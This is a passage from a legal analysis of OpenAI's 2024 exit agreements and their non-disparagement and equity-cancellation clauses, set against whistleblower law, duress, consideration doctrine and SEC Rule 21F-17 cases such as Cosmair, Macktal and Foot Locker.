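If he refuses, he is left with nothing under the original papers. Under the later version, he still has $2 million on paper but can't use it to buy a house. In either case, he keeps his right to sue. He can also say in public that the company is badly run, but he can't support this with unpublished test results because he is still bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined.

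Suppose Pratt signs, and a year later, before selling any of his units, he writes an article arguing from public information that OpenAI neglects safety. To take back his units under the release, OpenAI would have to prove a breach before a private arbitrator in San Francisco. If it succeeded, and the arbitrator also awarded $500,000 in damages and $300,000 in legal fees, Pratt would lose $2.8 million, which is $800,000 more than if he had refused to sign. If OpenAI lost, it would normally have to pay his legal fees.

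OpenAI could hurt Pratt without bringing that case or proving anything to an arbitrator, by leaving him out of the next tender offer. He could protect himself from this by selling all his units before he published the article, but OpenAI could still claim damages.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign. He described his decision in a few short comments on the forum LessWrong, where a user called simeon_c had suggested that donors reward him for refusing. Kokotajlo wrote that the equity he had given up was hard to value but was probably "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". When another user asked what he meant by the percentage, he explained that his family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. If Pratt were in the same position, refusing would cost him $2 million and leave his family with about $350,000.

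Kokotajlo said he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company in future. He did not yet know what he would want to say, was "a bit scared of media attention" and was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it. The confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say, so he was giving up a fortune mainly for the freedom to state opinions.

Kokotajlo may not have lost the money in the end. OpenAI said later in May that it had never taken vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". But he wrote about his equity as something he had already given up, so he evidently expected to lose it when he made his decision.

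### What the leaders knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May, the day after the first Vox report. He said OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity". He also said that its exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, but that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told employees in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that his team had noticed it about a month earlier and that the delay was "on me".

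Nothing published so far contradicts the claim that OpenAI never took back vested equity. But the claim is limited evidence of restraint, because if nearly everyone signed, the company had few occasions to cancel anything. Kokotajlo, the best-known exception, had left in April, so his 60 days had not run out when Altman posted. The claim also did not cover the threat to block sales, which could make units worthless to their owner without cancelling them.

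The claim not to have known is harder to assess. On 22 May Vox published the separation letter that Kwon had signed and the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023. It contained the clause cancelling the units of anyone who failed to deliver a release within 60 days. Altman had signed the agreement once for OpenAI GP, as manager, and twice on behalf of the members, under a power of attorney.

Altman had the chance to read the cancellation clause before he signed the agreement, but his signature doesn't prove that he did. The agreement runs to more than fifty pages, much of it about tax and transfers, and chief executives often sign such documents on their lawyers' advice. It was also an amended version of an earlier agreement, and if Kwon was right about 2019, the lawyers may have carried the clause over. The clause required a release of claims but didn't mention criticism, so Altman could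 have known about the clause without knowing that the release contained a lifelong ban on criticism.

Those points make his denial possible but not especially convincing. The clause gave the company he ran power over property worth millions to many of his employees, and he signed it thirteen months before saying he hadn't known about it. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted the documents.

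Kwon's signature is harder to explain. The letter was short and stated the condition plainly, and he signed it as the company's top lawyer. The published copy is from 2024, with the exact date removed. If he signed it before his team noticed the problem, he approved a letter containing the condition they later caught. If he signed it afterwards, OpenAI was still sending out the threat after noticing it. He may have signed a stack of form letters without reading them, and he did accept blame for the delay. Lightcap's name was on the release, which contained both the exchange for vested units and the ban on criticism.

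In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees involved themselves in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company by submitting a declaration from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of and involvement in the non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation.

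Markov's account matters because Altman's public post was ambiguous. "This was happening" might have meant that the clause existed, or that staff were using it to pressure departing employees. According to Futurism, Markov described a company-wide meeting at which Altman said he did not know the clause existed, which is a much clearer denial. But to judge whether that denial was false, Markov seems to have relied on the documents that Vox published soon afterwards. He did not describe a conversation in which Altman discussed the clause before then.

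Markov worked for a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, but his financial interest favored OpenAI. He told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. The judge declined to accept the former employees' brief, saying it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her.

When Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, Altman's honesty was a central issue. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that by the autumn of 2023 she did not always find him candid. Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026) reports that she also accused him of falsely telling her that lawyers had cleared the company to skip certain safety procedures. If she was right, his denial about the exit papers is somewhat less credible, because he had misled a close colleague about a serious matter.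 OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the attacks on him as "character assassination", according to California Insider. The jury found for OpenAI that May, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but it did not have to decide when Altman had learned what was in the exit papers, because Musk's claim was that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose.

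## When payment for silence becomes an unlawful threat

A judge deciding whether to enforce the promise that Pratt, the hypothetical engineer, made to OpenAI could begin by asking what the company gave him for it and whether a wrongful threat made him sign. She would ask the same questions about a promise to sell his car, and she could begin without considering what the promise to OpenAI stopped him from saying. The harm that silence does to outsiders falls under a separate defence, public policy.

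### Paying for a promise

Courts don't usually ask whether the price of a promise was fair. If Joan Tully, the dismissed battery engineer, takes $20,000 of new money for her silence, the money is consideration, and so would $200 be. But under the pre-existing duty rule, paying her only what the company already owes her is not consideration. Tully's company owes her $8,000 in pay and unused holiday, so if it makes her promise silence before paying it, the promise does not bind her. Without the rule, anyone who owed money could withhold it until the creditor gave something in return.

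Consideration is seldom a problem at the start of a job, Garfield explains, because the job itself counts as consideration for every promise in the contract. If the employer asks for silence later, a court may require something extra, such as a raise. Many American courts accept continued employment instead, on the theory that an employer who could dismiss someone tomorrow gives her something by keeping her on. An employer can't rely on that theory when the employee is already leaving.

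A promise can occasionally bind without consideration if the other side reasonably relied on it and only enforcement would avoid injustice. Garfield cites Cohen v. Cowles Media, in which a newspaper's source eventually recovered damages on this basis after the paper broke its promise not to name him. An employer would find this argument difficult because it would have to show that it acted to its detriment because the employee promised silence, and paying an existing debt hardly qualifies.

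An exception applies to honest disputes. Suppose Tully claims her $69,000 in severance and health cover, while the company sincerely believes she was at fault and is entitled to none of it. They settle for $40,000 and a promise of silence. The company has given up a real chance of paying nothing, so the promise binds her, even if a trial would have shown she was right. A company that invents an accusation to avoid paying gives up nothing and can't rely on the exception.

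### What the company already owes

To use the pre-existing duty rule, Tully has to show that she had a right to the money before she signed. Different laws decide this for different kinds of money.

A dismissed employee has the strongest protection for her wages. In California, the Labor Code requires her employer to pay her final wages, including pay for unused holiday, when it dismisses her. The Code also voids any release of a wage claim that the employer demands as a condition of paying those wages.

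American law does not generally require employers to pay severance, so the right to it depends mostly on contract. Tully has a right to six months' salary because her employment contract promised it without mentioning a release. A standing severance plan that covers many employees may instead fall under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 federal law that governs most private benefit plans. The written terms of such a plan set out who is paid and how much, and many plans pay only employees who sign a release.

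ERISA also covers most employers' health plans. It protects earned pensions strongly, but an employer can usually end health cover unless it has promised otherwise. Tully's company promised six months. After that she can use COBRA, a 1985 federal law that lets most people who lose their jobs stay in the employer's plan at their own expense, usually for up to 18 months. The employer can charge them 102 per cent of the full cost, so Tully would pay $1,530 a month for cover that costs $1,500. An employer may refuse people COBRA cover if it dismissed them for gross misconduct, but not because they declined to sign an exit agreement.

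An employee's right to equity depends mainly on the company's agreements and the law of the state where it is organised. Wage law might protect it too. In 2009 California's Supreme Court let Citigroup keep a former stockbroker's restricted shares because he had resigned before they vested and so had not earned them. By that reasoning, vested shares look more like wages. But OpenAI's profit participation units are an unusual kind of property, and a federal appeals court had held in 1999 that stock options were not wages under the California Labor Code. Anyone who signed OpenAI's release would have had trouble raising the question, because the release waived claims under ERISA and the California Labor Code, except those the law does not let an employee waive.

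### When pressure becomes duress

A promise supported by consideration may still fail because of how the company obtained it. The usual American statement of the rule is in the second Restatement of Contracts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow. As Garfield quotes it, a person can cancel a contract if an "improper threat" induced her to sign and left her "no reasonable alternative".

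Being desperate for money does not by itself invalidate a contract. The other side must have done something wrongful to create or exploit the pressure. A standard example is a bad-faith threat to break an existing contract. In Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development, a 1984 California case, a developer owed an excavation firm about $72,000. The developer knew the firm faced ruin without the money and offered $50,000 if it would give up the rest. The firm signed, then sued and won the balance.

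Duress makes a contract voidable, so it remains in force until the victim cancels it. She can lose the right to cancel by waiting too long after the pressure ends or by continuing to accept the benefits. A clause like the one in OpenAI's release, in which the employee declares that she signed "without any duress", does little to prove that she signed freely, because if the company coerced her signature, it also coerced that declaration.

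### Was Wigand's agreement extorted?

Jeffrey Wigand would probably have lost if he had argued that his November 1993 agreement with Brown and Williamson lacked consideration. The company had sued him for discussing his severance with a serving executive, which he seems to have done, and it dropped the suit in return for the agreement. The complaint was petty, but dropping it gave him something of value unless the company knew it had no case. A court would not ask whether that was worth a lifetime of silence.

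The claim that the company extorted his signature is a separate argument, and the settlement does not automatically defeat it, because people can settle lawsuits under duress. Wigand would first have had to show that the company still owed him the pay and health cover it had stopped. The company would have replied that he broke the agreement first. But a trivial breach does not normally free the other side from paying, and a complaint to a friend about severance terms did the company little visible harm. The company's position would have been much stronger if the March agreement had made every payment conditional on keeping the terms secret.

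He would also have had to show bad faith. A company may sue over a broken promise and offer to drop the suit in return for a new one. The best evidence against Brown and Williamson is that the new agreement went far beyond its complaint. A judge could infer from this that the suit was a pretext, or could accept that the company had just caught its former research chief talking and was nervous about what else he might say.

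Wigand's lack of practical alternatives is probably the strongest part of his case. He could have fought the suit, claimed the missing payments and asked the judge for an emergency order restoring them. COBRA probably also gave him a right to buy health cover through the company's plan until about September 1994. Those options might have been enough to defeat the claim of a single man with savings, but Wigand had no salary to pay the premiums and a sick daughter who could not wait for a judgment.

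He took the payments for another sixteen months after signing, which would have weakened his case because the company could say he had accepted the bargain. He could answer that the money was his anyway, and that he was hardly free to object while the company could stop the payments again.

In April 1996 Wigand's lawyers asked a Kentucky court to declare his agreements with the company unenforceable. The title of their brief, which Garfield cites, refers to public policy but not duress. They may have thought duress the weaker argument. Even if it had succeeded, it could have undone only the November settlement, leaving Wigand bound by the promises he had made before the company stopped his pay.

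Courts can also strike out a term as unconscionable, meaning that one side had no real choice and the term is grossly one-sided. Garfield thinks this defence fits a ban on disclosing anything learned in a job, because such a ban may keep the employee from working in her industry again. Wigand's agreement contained such a ban, but judges apply the defence most readily to junior staff who sign standard forms, and he had been a senior executive.

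### Did OpenAI's staff already own their units?

Pratt's case is almost the reverse of Wigand's, because his better argument is that OpenAI gave him no consideration for his silence. He had earned his units before he resigned, and the release offered him only the right to keep them.

An American lawyer made this argument in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The lawyer was not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts. The post acknowledged that the argument might fail if OpenAI had defined "general release" in some unusual way or had added a small extra benefit, such as its own promise not to disparage the employee.

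The release contains no such promise by OpenAI. The closest it comes is the arbitration clause, in which both sides give up their right to a jury. Courts don't assess whether a promise is worth what was given in exchange, so OpenAI could argue that its agreement to arbitrate was consideration for everything Pratt agreed to. That reading would be strained, because the release's first paragraph, headed "In consideration for this Agreement", lists only the units. The release is also worded as a settlement of claims, but an engineer who resigns on good terms has no dispute to settle.

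OpenAI's best reply is that Pratt never owned the units outright. The holding company's agreement always made them conditional on a release of claims within 60 days of his departure. On this view, when he left, OpenAI was only asking for a release it had already paid for by granting the units.

A Delaware case supports part of this reply. Doorly set up a competitor to his employer, North American Fire, while still working there, according to Fox Rothschild's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Consideration for Restrictive Covenants Is Determined at Time of Execution*. The company dismissed him, and under his grant agreement he automatically forfeited his vested and unvested units. A lower court held that his promises not to compete had lapsed, because the units were all he had received in exchange. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in February 2026, holding that consideration is "measured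 at the time of contracting", according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract* (2026).

By the same logic, the original grant of units can be consideration for a release that Pratt promised when he accepted them, but not for promises he first made when he left, because OpenAI gave him nothing new at that point. OpenAI's reply therefore works only if the release he originally agreed to deliver included the ban on criticism.

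The wording of OpenAI's holding company agreement makes that doubtful. It calls for a release "with regard to all matters relating to the Company" up to the member's departure. Such a release covers past events, whereas a ban on criticism restricts what Pratt can say for the rest of his life. The agreement's exception for events after he leaves is another reason for doubt, although the drafters were probably thinking of lawsuits.

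OpenAI would point to its power to decide whether a release was acceptable. Elsewhere in the agreement, papers for a transfer of units need only be "reasonably satisfactory", so the drafters could have required reasonableness here and did not. But they also did not give the company the "sole and absolute discretion" that several other clauses grant it. In any case, the document it accepts or rejects must still be a release of claims.

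Sam Altman later seemed to concede the point about ownership. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he wrote, "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and said that the cancellation provision should never have been in any document. His apology does not change the agreement, and a court would give the agreement more weight, but the agreement also favours Pratt. OpenAI could probably require him to release his claims to keep his units, but probably could not require him to promise silence as well.

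If he persuaded an arbitrator that the whole release was void, OpenAI could reply that he had never delivered a valid one and so had lost his units. He would therefore do better to attack only the added promises. The release supports this approach because it provides that if one term is invalid, the others survive.

Duress would be harder for Pratt to prove. Threatening to cancel units without a right to do so is wrongful, but he had an alternative. He could send in a plain release of his own, as a commenter on *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* suggested, and challenge OpenAI to reject it. That was risky, but he could not have sold the units before the next tender offer anyway, so a slow legal process would have hurt him less than it would have hurt Wigand.

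### Forfeiture for competing and forfeiture for speaking

If OpenAI had written into every grant of units that the holder would lose them if she ever criticised the company, Pratt's argument about consideration would not have applied. Two Delaware decisions from 2024 suggest that the law might then have favoured the company.

The first involved the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, whose partnership agreement let it withhold money from former partners who competed with it. A lower court found the term unreasonable. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2024, observing that people may make "good and bad contracts" and that the law enforces both, as Epstein Becker Green's *Free to Forfeit* reports. Delaware's partnership statute helped the firm because it permits penalties and forfeitures that ordinary commercial contracts cannot include, according to McCarter & English's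 *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies That Forfeiture for Competition Provisions Are Distinct From Restrictive Covenants*.

The second case was about whether the same rule applied to people less powerful than Cantor's partners. Robert Rutledge managed a plant in Florida for LKQ, a car parts company, on a salary of $109,000. He had accepted stock awards on terms that required him to give back the shares, or the proceeds, if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He resigned in 2021 and joined a competitor within that period. LKQ demanded the proceeds of eight years of awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

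In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, Seitz (2024) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that the Cantor rule applies beyond partnerships. Under the employee choice doctrine, a court does not ask whether a forfeiture for competing is reasonable, so long as the employee left voluntarily. Rutledge could work wherever he liked, but his contract required him to forfeit money from his stock if he joined a competitor. The rule applied even though LKQ wanted back money he had already received. Schlueter and Donovan report in *Seventh Circuit Rules Forfeiture-for-Competition Clauses Under Delaware Law Enforceable* that a federal appeals court then applied this ruling and found the stock agreements enforceable.

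This reasoning is weaker when applied to speech, where a former employee must choose between criticising the company and keeping the equity. Someone who joins a competitor gets a new salary, and a competitor who wants him badly enough can compensate him for what he forfeits. Nobody normally pays a critic $2 million for an article. Seitz also reasoned that a forfeiture for competing does not "deprive the public of the employee's services". A forfeiture that deters a critic does deprive the public of what he would have said, and perhaps no other employee could say it.

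The length of the restriction also matters, since Rutledge had to wait nine months while OpenAI's ban had no end. Seitz left open whether a court should review a forfeiture so extreme in length and hardship that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice. A lifelong condition would be a good candidate for that review, although OpenAI could argue that its engineers were sophisticated.

None of these rulings, including the one from 2026, concerned a forfeiture for speaking. Other states may also treat forfeitures differently. Illinois courts must ask whether a forfeiture for competing is reasonable, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. California, whose law governs OpenAI's exit release, refuses to enforce most promises not to compete. Even in Delaware, the rulings give little support to the documents OpenAI actually used. Rutledge had agreed to the condition when he accepted his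 stock, but OpenAI's staff first saw the ban on criticism when they were leaving.

### The comparison with blackmail

If Tully's company approaches her and offers $20,000 for her silence about the battery fires, she may lawfully accept. If she approaches the company and threatens to tell a newspaper about the fires unless it pays her $20,000, she has probably committed blackmail. In both cases the secret and the price are the same, and she is free to talk to the newspaper. For Garfield, the difference is the threat, since a person may be entitled to do something without being entitled to demand money by threatening to do it.

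In exit agreements, unlike in blackmail, the company with the secret threatens the person who knows it. *Blackmail and the Wrongful Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025), an article in a University of California, Davis law journal, argues that courts and legislatures should still learn from blackmail law. It notes that judges mostly see secrecy agreements when someone is willing to fight over one in open court, so the reported cases are a poor guide to how people use them. Blackmail law, by contrast, already treats some bargains for silence as morally wrong.

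The first Restatement of Contracts (1932) went much further and declared any bargain to conceal "discreditable facts" illegal, whether or not anyone had made a threat. One of its examples was a politician who pays to suppress old letters that contradict his current position. Garfield found only two later cases that cited the rule, and the second Restatement has no equivalent. He thinks banning all contracts of silence to stop blackmail is excessive, since people make many of them without coercion.

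Under the second Restatement's more useful test, a threat to do something lawful can be improper if the resulting bargain is unfair and the threatened act would hurt the victim without significantly benefiting the person making the threat. Tully's company clearly makes no improper threat when it offers her $20,000 and says she can take it or leave it. If she refuses, the company saves $20,000 and she is no worse off than before. A threat to sue her for revealing a trade secret would normally be acceptable too, provided the company believed in its claim.

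OpenAI's later threat to exclude Pratt, a former employee, from future tender offers is a closer case, because carrying it out might not have broken any contract. But it would have left him unable to sell his units, and it is hard to see what OpenAI would have gained from stopping an investor from buying them, other than his silence. Any other reasons the company had for limiting who took part would apply whether or not he signed. If OpenAI would have let him back in just for signing, the exclusion served mainly as a threat.

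## Reports to government that an exit agreement cannot forbid

If OpenAI had paid Pratt, the hypothetical engineer, $2 million in new money for his silence and given him a year to think it over, he would have no argument about consideration or duress, and he might well have to keep his criticism to himself for life. But he could still report a crime to the authorities. Under the public policy defence, a court asks whether enforcing a promise would harm the public more than it serves the parties, and a promise to keep information from law enforcement is likely to fail that test. Statutes also create protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that an employer may not punish and often may not use a contract to prevent.

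### Why a regulator is different from a newspaper

Joan Tully, the battery engineer, knows that three of forty cells caught fire in a test. She could tell a newspaper or the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that handles recalls. Her employer has much less to fear from the agency, which can demand the test records and hear the company's explanation before it acts, and which must generally keep trade secrets confidential. If Tully is mistaken or spiteful, the company has to answer an inquiry but probably keeps its customers. An employer's best reasons for wanting silence concern competitors and the public, so they hardly apply to reports made to an official.

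The promise also keeps information from the Commission, which never agreed to it. Congress gave the Commission the job of finding dangerous products, and it depends partly on insiders to know where to look. Tully can sell her age discrimination claim because any damages would be hers, but she has no right to sell the Commission's chance to learn about the fires.

This reasoning assumes that some agency has the power to act and wants to. A right to report is of little use to someone whose regulator is indifferent, or who is worried about something no agency regulates.

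### Severance that stopped after a discrimination charge

In March 1986 Cosmair fired Robert Terry, a 53-year-old sales representative in Texas for its L'Oréal hair care division, after 18 years with the company. It offered him 37 weeks of pay and medical cover in return for a release of claims, then raised the offer to 39 weeks. Terry signed three days after his dismissal, without consulting his lawyer. On 7 April he filed a charge of age discrimination with the EEOC, and when Cosmair learned of the charge, it stopped his benefits.

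A judge granted the EEOC's request to restore Terry's severance while the case continued, and the Fifth Circuit largely upheld the order in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Cosmair, Inc* (1987). It reasoned that Terry had given up "claims and demands", and that a charge is neither because its purpose is to inform the agency, not to recover money. The court concluded that he had kept his promise and that stopping his severance was illegal retaliation.

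Cosmair argued that both sides had meant the release to cover charges. The court said that, if so, the promise was void, because no private agreement may deny the EEOC information it relies on to enforce the law. Terry's charge had also named two colleagues who he said had lost their jobs because of their age. If his silence had been enforceable, the EEOC might not have heard about them.

Terry would have received no severance without signing, and Cosmair could lawfully have offered him none. But it could not start paying him and then stop because he had gone to the EEOC. The court kept the order in force for the whole company because Cosmair's human resources director had testified that he told all employees their payments would stop if they filed a charge.

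The ruling gave employees limited protection. Terry could still give up his right to damages, even in a lawsuit that the EEOC brought on his behalf, so he could report discrimination but might get nothing for it. The court did not decide whether an employer may stop payments when an employee breaks a valid release. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary order, the court had to find only that the EEOC would probably win. The ruling would not have helped Wigand much six years later, because Brown and Williamson stopped his benefits over a conversation with a former colleague, not a report to an agency.

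The same principle applies to people who help with somebody else's case. The EEOC cites a 1987 decision in which a federal court struck out a condition in U.S. Steel's retirement plan. The plan gave higher benefits to people who promised not to assist the agency's investigations.

### A nuclear electrician's $35,000

Joseph Macktal was an electrician for Brown & Root, the company building the Comanche Peak nuclear power plant in Texas. Brown & Root had no connection with the tobacco company Brown and Williamson. Macktal left in January 1986 after complaining about safety, and claimed that his employer had forced him out. He took that claim to the Department of Labor under the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects nuclear workers from retaliation.

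On the day of the hearing, in November 1986, the lawyers settled for $35,000, of which $15,000 went to Macktal and $20,000 to his lawyers. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (1991), he agreed in paragraph 3 not to testify voluntarily in any proceeding about the plant's safety, and to take reasonable steps to resist a subpoena. His lawyers promised not to call him as a witness. He later alleged that they had threatened to drop him and charge him $12,000 if he refused the deal.

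The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, was the agency that most needed his information. It knew about the deal and had said in December 1988 that it saw no violation of federal law, Peterson reported in The Washington Post in 1989. While a Senate subcommittee was investigating, the NRC changed its position and told plant operators that such agreements were "not acceptable". In April 1989 it ordered the operators to tell people who had already signed one to disregard the restriction.

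That November the Secretary of Labor struck out paragraph 3 as contrary to public policy and approved the rest of the settlement. Macktal, who by then wanted out of the whole settlement, appealed. The Fifth Circuit held that the Secretary could not rewrite the settlement. Under the Act she was a party to any settlement of a complaint, so she had to accept the agreement as written, reject it, or get both sides to agree to a change.

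A later Secretary, Robert Reich, rejected the settlement in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993). By then Brown & Root had promised not to use paragraph 3 to stop Macktal from talking to the NRC, and argued that this resolved the problem. Reich disagreed because the promise might not cover other agencies or bind the other companies that the settlement protected. He also worried that other whistleblowers would see the clause in an approved settlement and think it lawful.

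Macktal won his freedom to testify but lost his case. When his original complaint was heard in 1996, the law that applied to him did not protect complaints made only within the company, because Congress had changed it in 1992, too late for him. He had also told his managers in a memo that he meant to go to the NRC, and the Fifth Circuit held in *Macktal v. United States Department of Labor* (1999) that the Act protected that statement. But in the same memo he had asked the company to relieve him of his duties, which it could reasonably take as a resignation.

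Macktal's settlement came before an official only because he had filed a complaint under a law that made the Secretary of Labor a party. No official sees most exit agreements. When a complaint does reach the Department of Labor, its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) now takes a similar position. Zuckerman Law's *Does OSHA prohibit gag clauses in settlement agreements?* explains that OSHA will not approve a settlement that requires a whistleblower to give the employer part of a government award.

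An ordinary departing employee such as Pratt would usually be better off under the approach in Cosmair, where the court held that the void promise did not invalidate the rest of the release. He could report to an agency and keep what the agreement gave him, whereas Macktal faced a demand for his money back when the Secretary rejected the whole settlement.

### An offer that broke the law

Unlike Terry and Macktal, John Delcore did not accept an employer's money, but he still had a case. He was an electrical foreman for a subcontractor at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut until the subcontractor dismissed him in September 1987. He complained to the NRC and later sued the subcontractor and the plant's operator, Connecticut Light & Power.

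In February 1989 the operator's lawyers sent Delcore a draft settlement. It would have barred him from appearing voluntarily as a witness or party in any case involving either company, and required him to take whatever reasonable steps the companies suggested to resist a subpoena. He could have told the NRC about dangers at the plant, but not in a way likely to bring his report to anyone else's attention. His lawyer asked for changes, and in April the operator ended the talks.

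In *Connecticut Light & Power v. Secretary of Labor* (1996), a federal appeals court in New York ruled 2–1 that offering these terms violated the Energy Reorganization Act, even though Delcore had turned them down. The majority compared the offer to a dismissal because both were ways of "keeping an employee quiet". It did not accept that an employer could avoid the Act by presenting the restriction as a choice.

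The dissenting judge thought this made no sense, because Delcore had no right to a settlement and the company's withdrawal of its offer left him where he had been before. The same reasoning usually makes an offer of new money lawful. It is hard to fault in Delcore's case alone, but it is weaker as an account of what the company was doing. The company itself described such clauses as commonplace, and people who accept one have promised not to come forward. If only an accepted offer could break the law, enforcing the Act would depend on complaints from the people the agreement had silenced.

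The ruling is narrow in other ways. The penalty was light, as the Secretary ordered the companies only to stop discriminating, circulate the decision and pay Delcore's costs and expenses. The appeals court also deferred to the Secretary's reading of an unclear statute, as federal courts then did. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. It left earlier rulings in place, but a court facing the same question under another law would now have to decide for itself. Nuclear workers no longer depend on the Secretary's reading, because the NRC adopted a rule in 1990 that forbids such terms outright.

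The dissenting judge also argued that a former employee is not an "employee", so the Act did not protect Delcore. Cosmair had tried the same argument against Terry. In 1997 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it for the main federal discrimination law, but employers can still raise it under other laws that protect "employees" without mentioning former ones.

### The SEC's rule and its penalties

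The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has a broader rule. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress created a programme to reward whistleblowers, and the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 the next year to protect it. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* quotes the rule's central provision, which says nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

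The rule applies in every industry, and the SEC can act before an employee loses anything. It first did so in April 2015, against the engineering company KBR, the successor to Macktal's old employer. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that it might dismiss them if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its lawyers' approval. The SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) acknowledged no apparent case of KBR stopping anyone from reporting. The company still paid $130,000, without admitting or denying the charges, and added a sentence telling employees they could go to the authorities.

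Several later cases concerned payments to departing employees. In September 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because it had made deferred pay conditional on departing employees stating that they had filed no complaint with a government agency. That month the SEC also penalised the energy company Monolith Resources, because the rule covers privately held companies too. Less than two weeks later, Workforce Bulletin reported, the SEC fined a commercial property firm $375,000 over its separation agreements. A year later it settled with seven companies. Claims Journal's *U.S. SEC Hits 7 Public Companies with Penalties for Violating Whistleblower Protections* (2024) reports that Acadia Healthcare paid $1.39 million and the credit bureau TransUnion $312,000.

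Some companies let departing employees report to the government but made them give up any reward for doing so. When penalties in a case exceed $1 million, the SEC pays a qualifying whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. If Pratt's report led the SEC to collect $20 million, he would receive between $2 million and $6 million, enough to replace the units he had risked. If he had waived the award, he could still report, but he would take the same risk with no prospect of payment.

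The shoe retailer Foot Locker used such a waiver. About 148 departing employees signed it between 2020 and 2024 to receive severance, according to the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026). They included senior executives and finance and legal staff, the people most likely to notice a securities fraud. The company paid $148,000, which Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calculates as $1,000 per agreement.

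A $1,000 penalty will not deter a company willing to pay $20,000 for the same signature. Publicity, legal fees and the risk that the next penalty will be closer to D. E. Shaw's probably matter more. Enforcement also depends on who runs the SEC. Debevoise notes that the agency had reached no such settlement since the administration changed in January 2025. Troutman (2026) reads the case as a sign that the SEC will keep enforcing the rule under its new chair, Paul Atkins, but one settlement is weak evidence of that.

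The programme also rewards people for going to the SEC rather than the press. A man told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme and later took the same information to the SEC, whose investigation was by then well under way. A federal appeals court held in September 2026 that he was not entitled to an award, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*.

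### The complaint about OpenAI

In June 2024, a month after Vox published OpenAI's exit papers, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC. Their lawyer was Stephen Kohn, who had represented Macktal in the 1991 appeal. On 1 July they followed the complaint with a letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, and the letter became public two weeks later.

They alleged four violations: OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, the agreements were themselves secret, and staff had to give up the awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) also reports the last allegation. The letter asked the SEC to investigate even if OpenAI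 had since reformed, as the SEC had penalised KBR after that company agreed to change its wording.

OpenAI is a private company, but it raises money from investors, so securities law applies to what it tells them. If it assured investors that it had tested a model carefully when it had not, an employee who knew this could report it under Rule 21F-17. Even a dangerous safety problem would not normally qualify if the company had described it honestly to investors.

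The complaint does not closely match the exit papers that Vox published. The 2024 release permitted some communication with government agencies, which gives OpenAI an answer to the charge that it forbade all reports. But the complaint also covered agreements that people signed when they joined, and other versions may have been more restrictive. Even a partial exception might not have been enough, because the SEC has penalised companies that allowed reports but took away the reward for making them.

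The whistleblowers' lawyers also pointed to the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI whistleblowers file complaint with SEC on illegal NDAs*. Since 2016 that law has let people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Pratt could rely on it even if OpenAI's technical details were trade secrets, but only if he suspected that somebody had broken the law.

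OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a long-standing supporter of whistleblower laws, asked Sam Altman for the revised agreements and for the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. His staff had already requested records twice in July. OpenAI had not supplied them when he wrote, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

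Kohn said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. No penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public, and Debevoise's account of the gap before Foot Locker makes a settlement between January 2025 and May 2026 very unlikely. The SEC does not usually announce when it closes an inquiry, so it may have looked into the complaint and dropped it. The lack of a public penalty is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's agreements were lawful.

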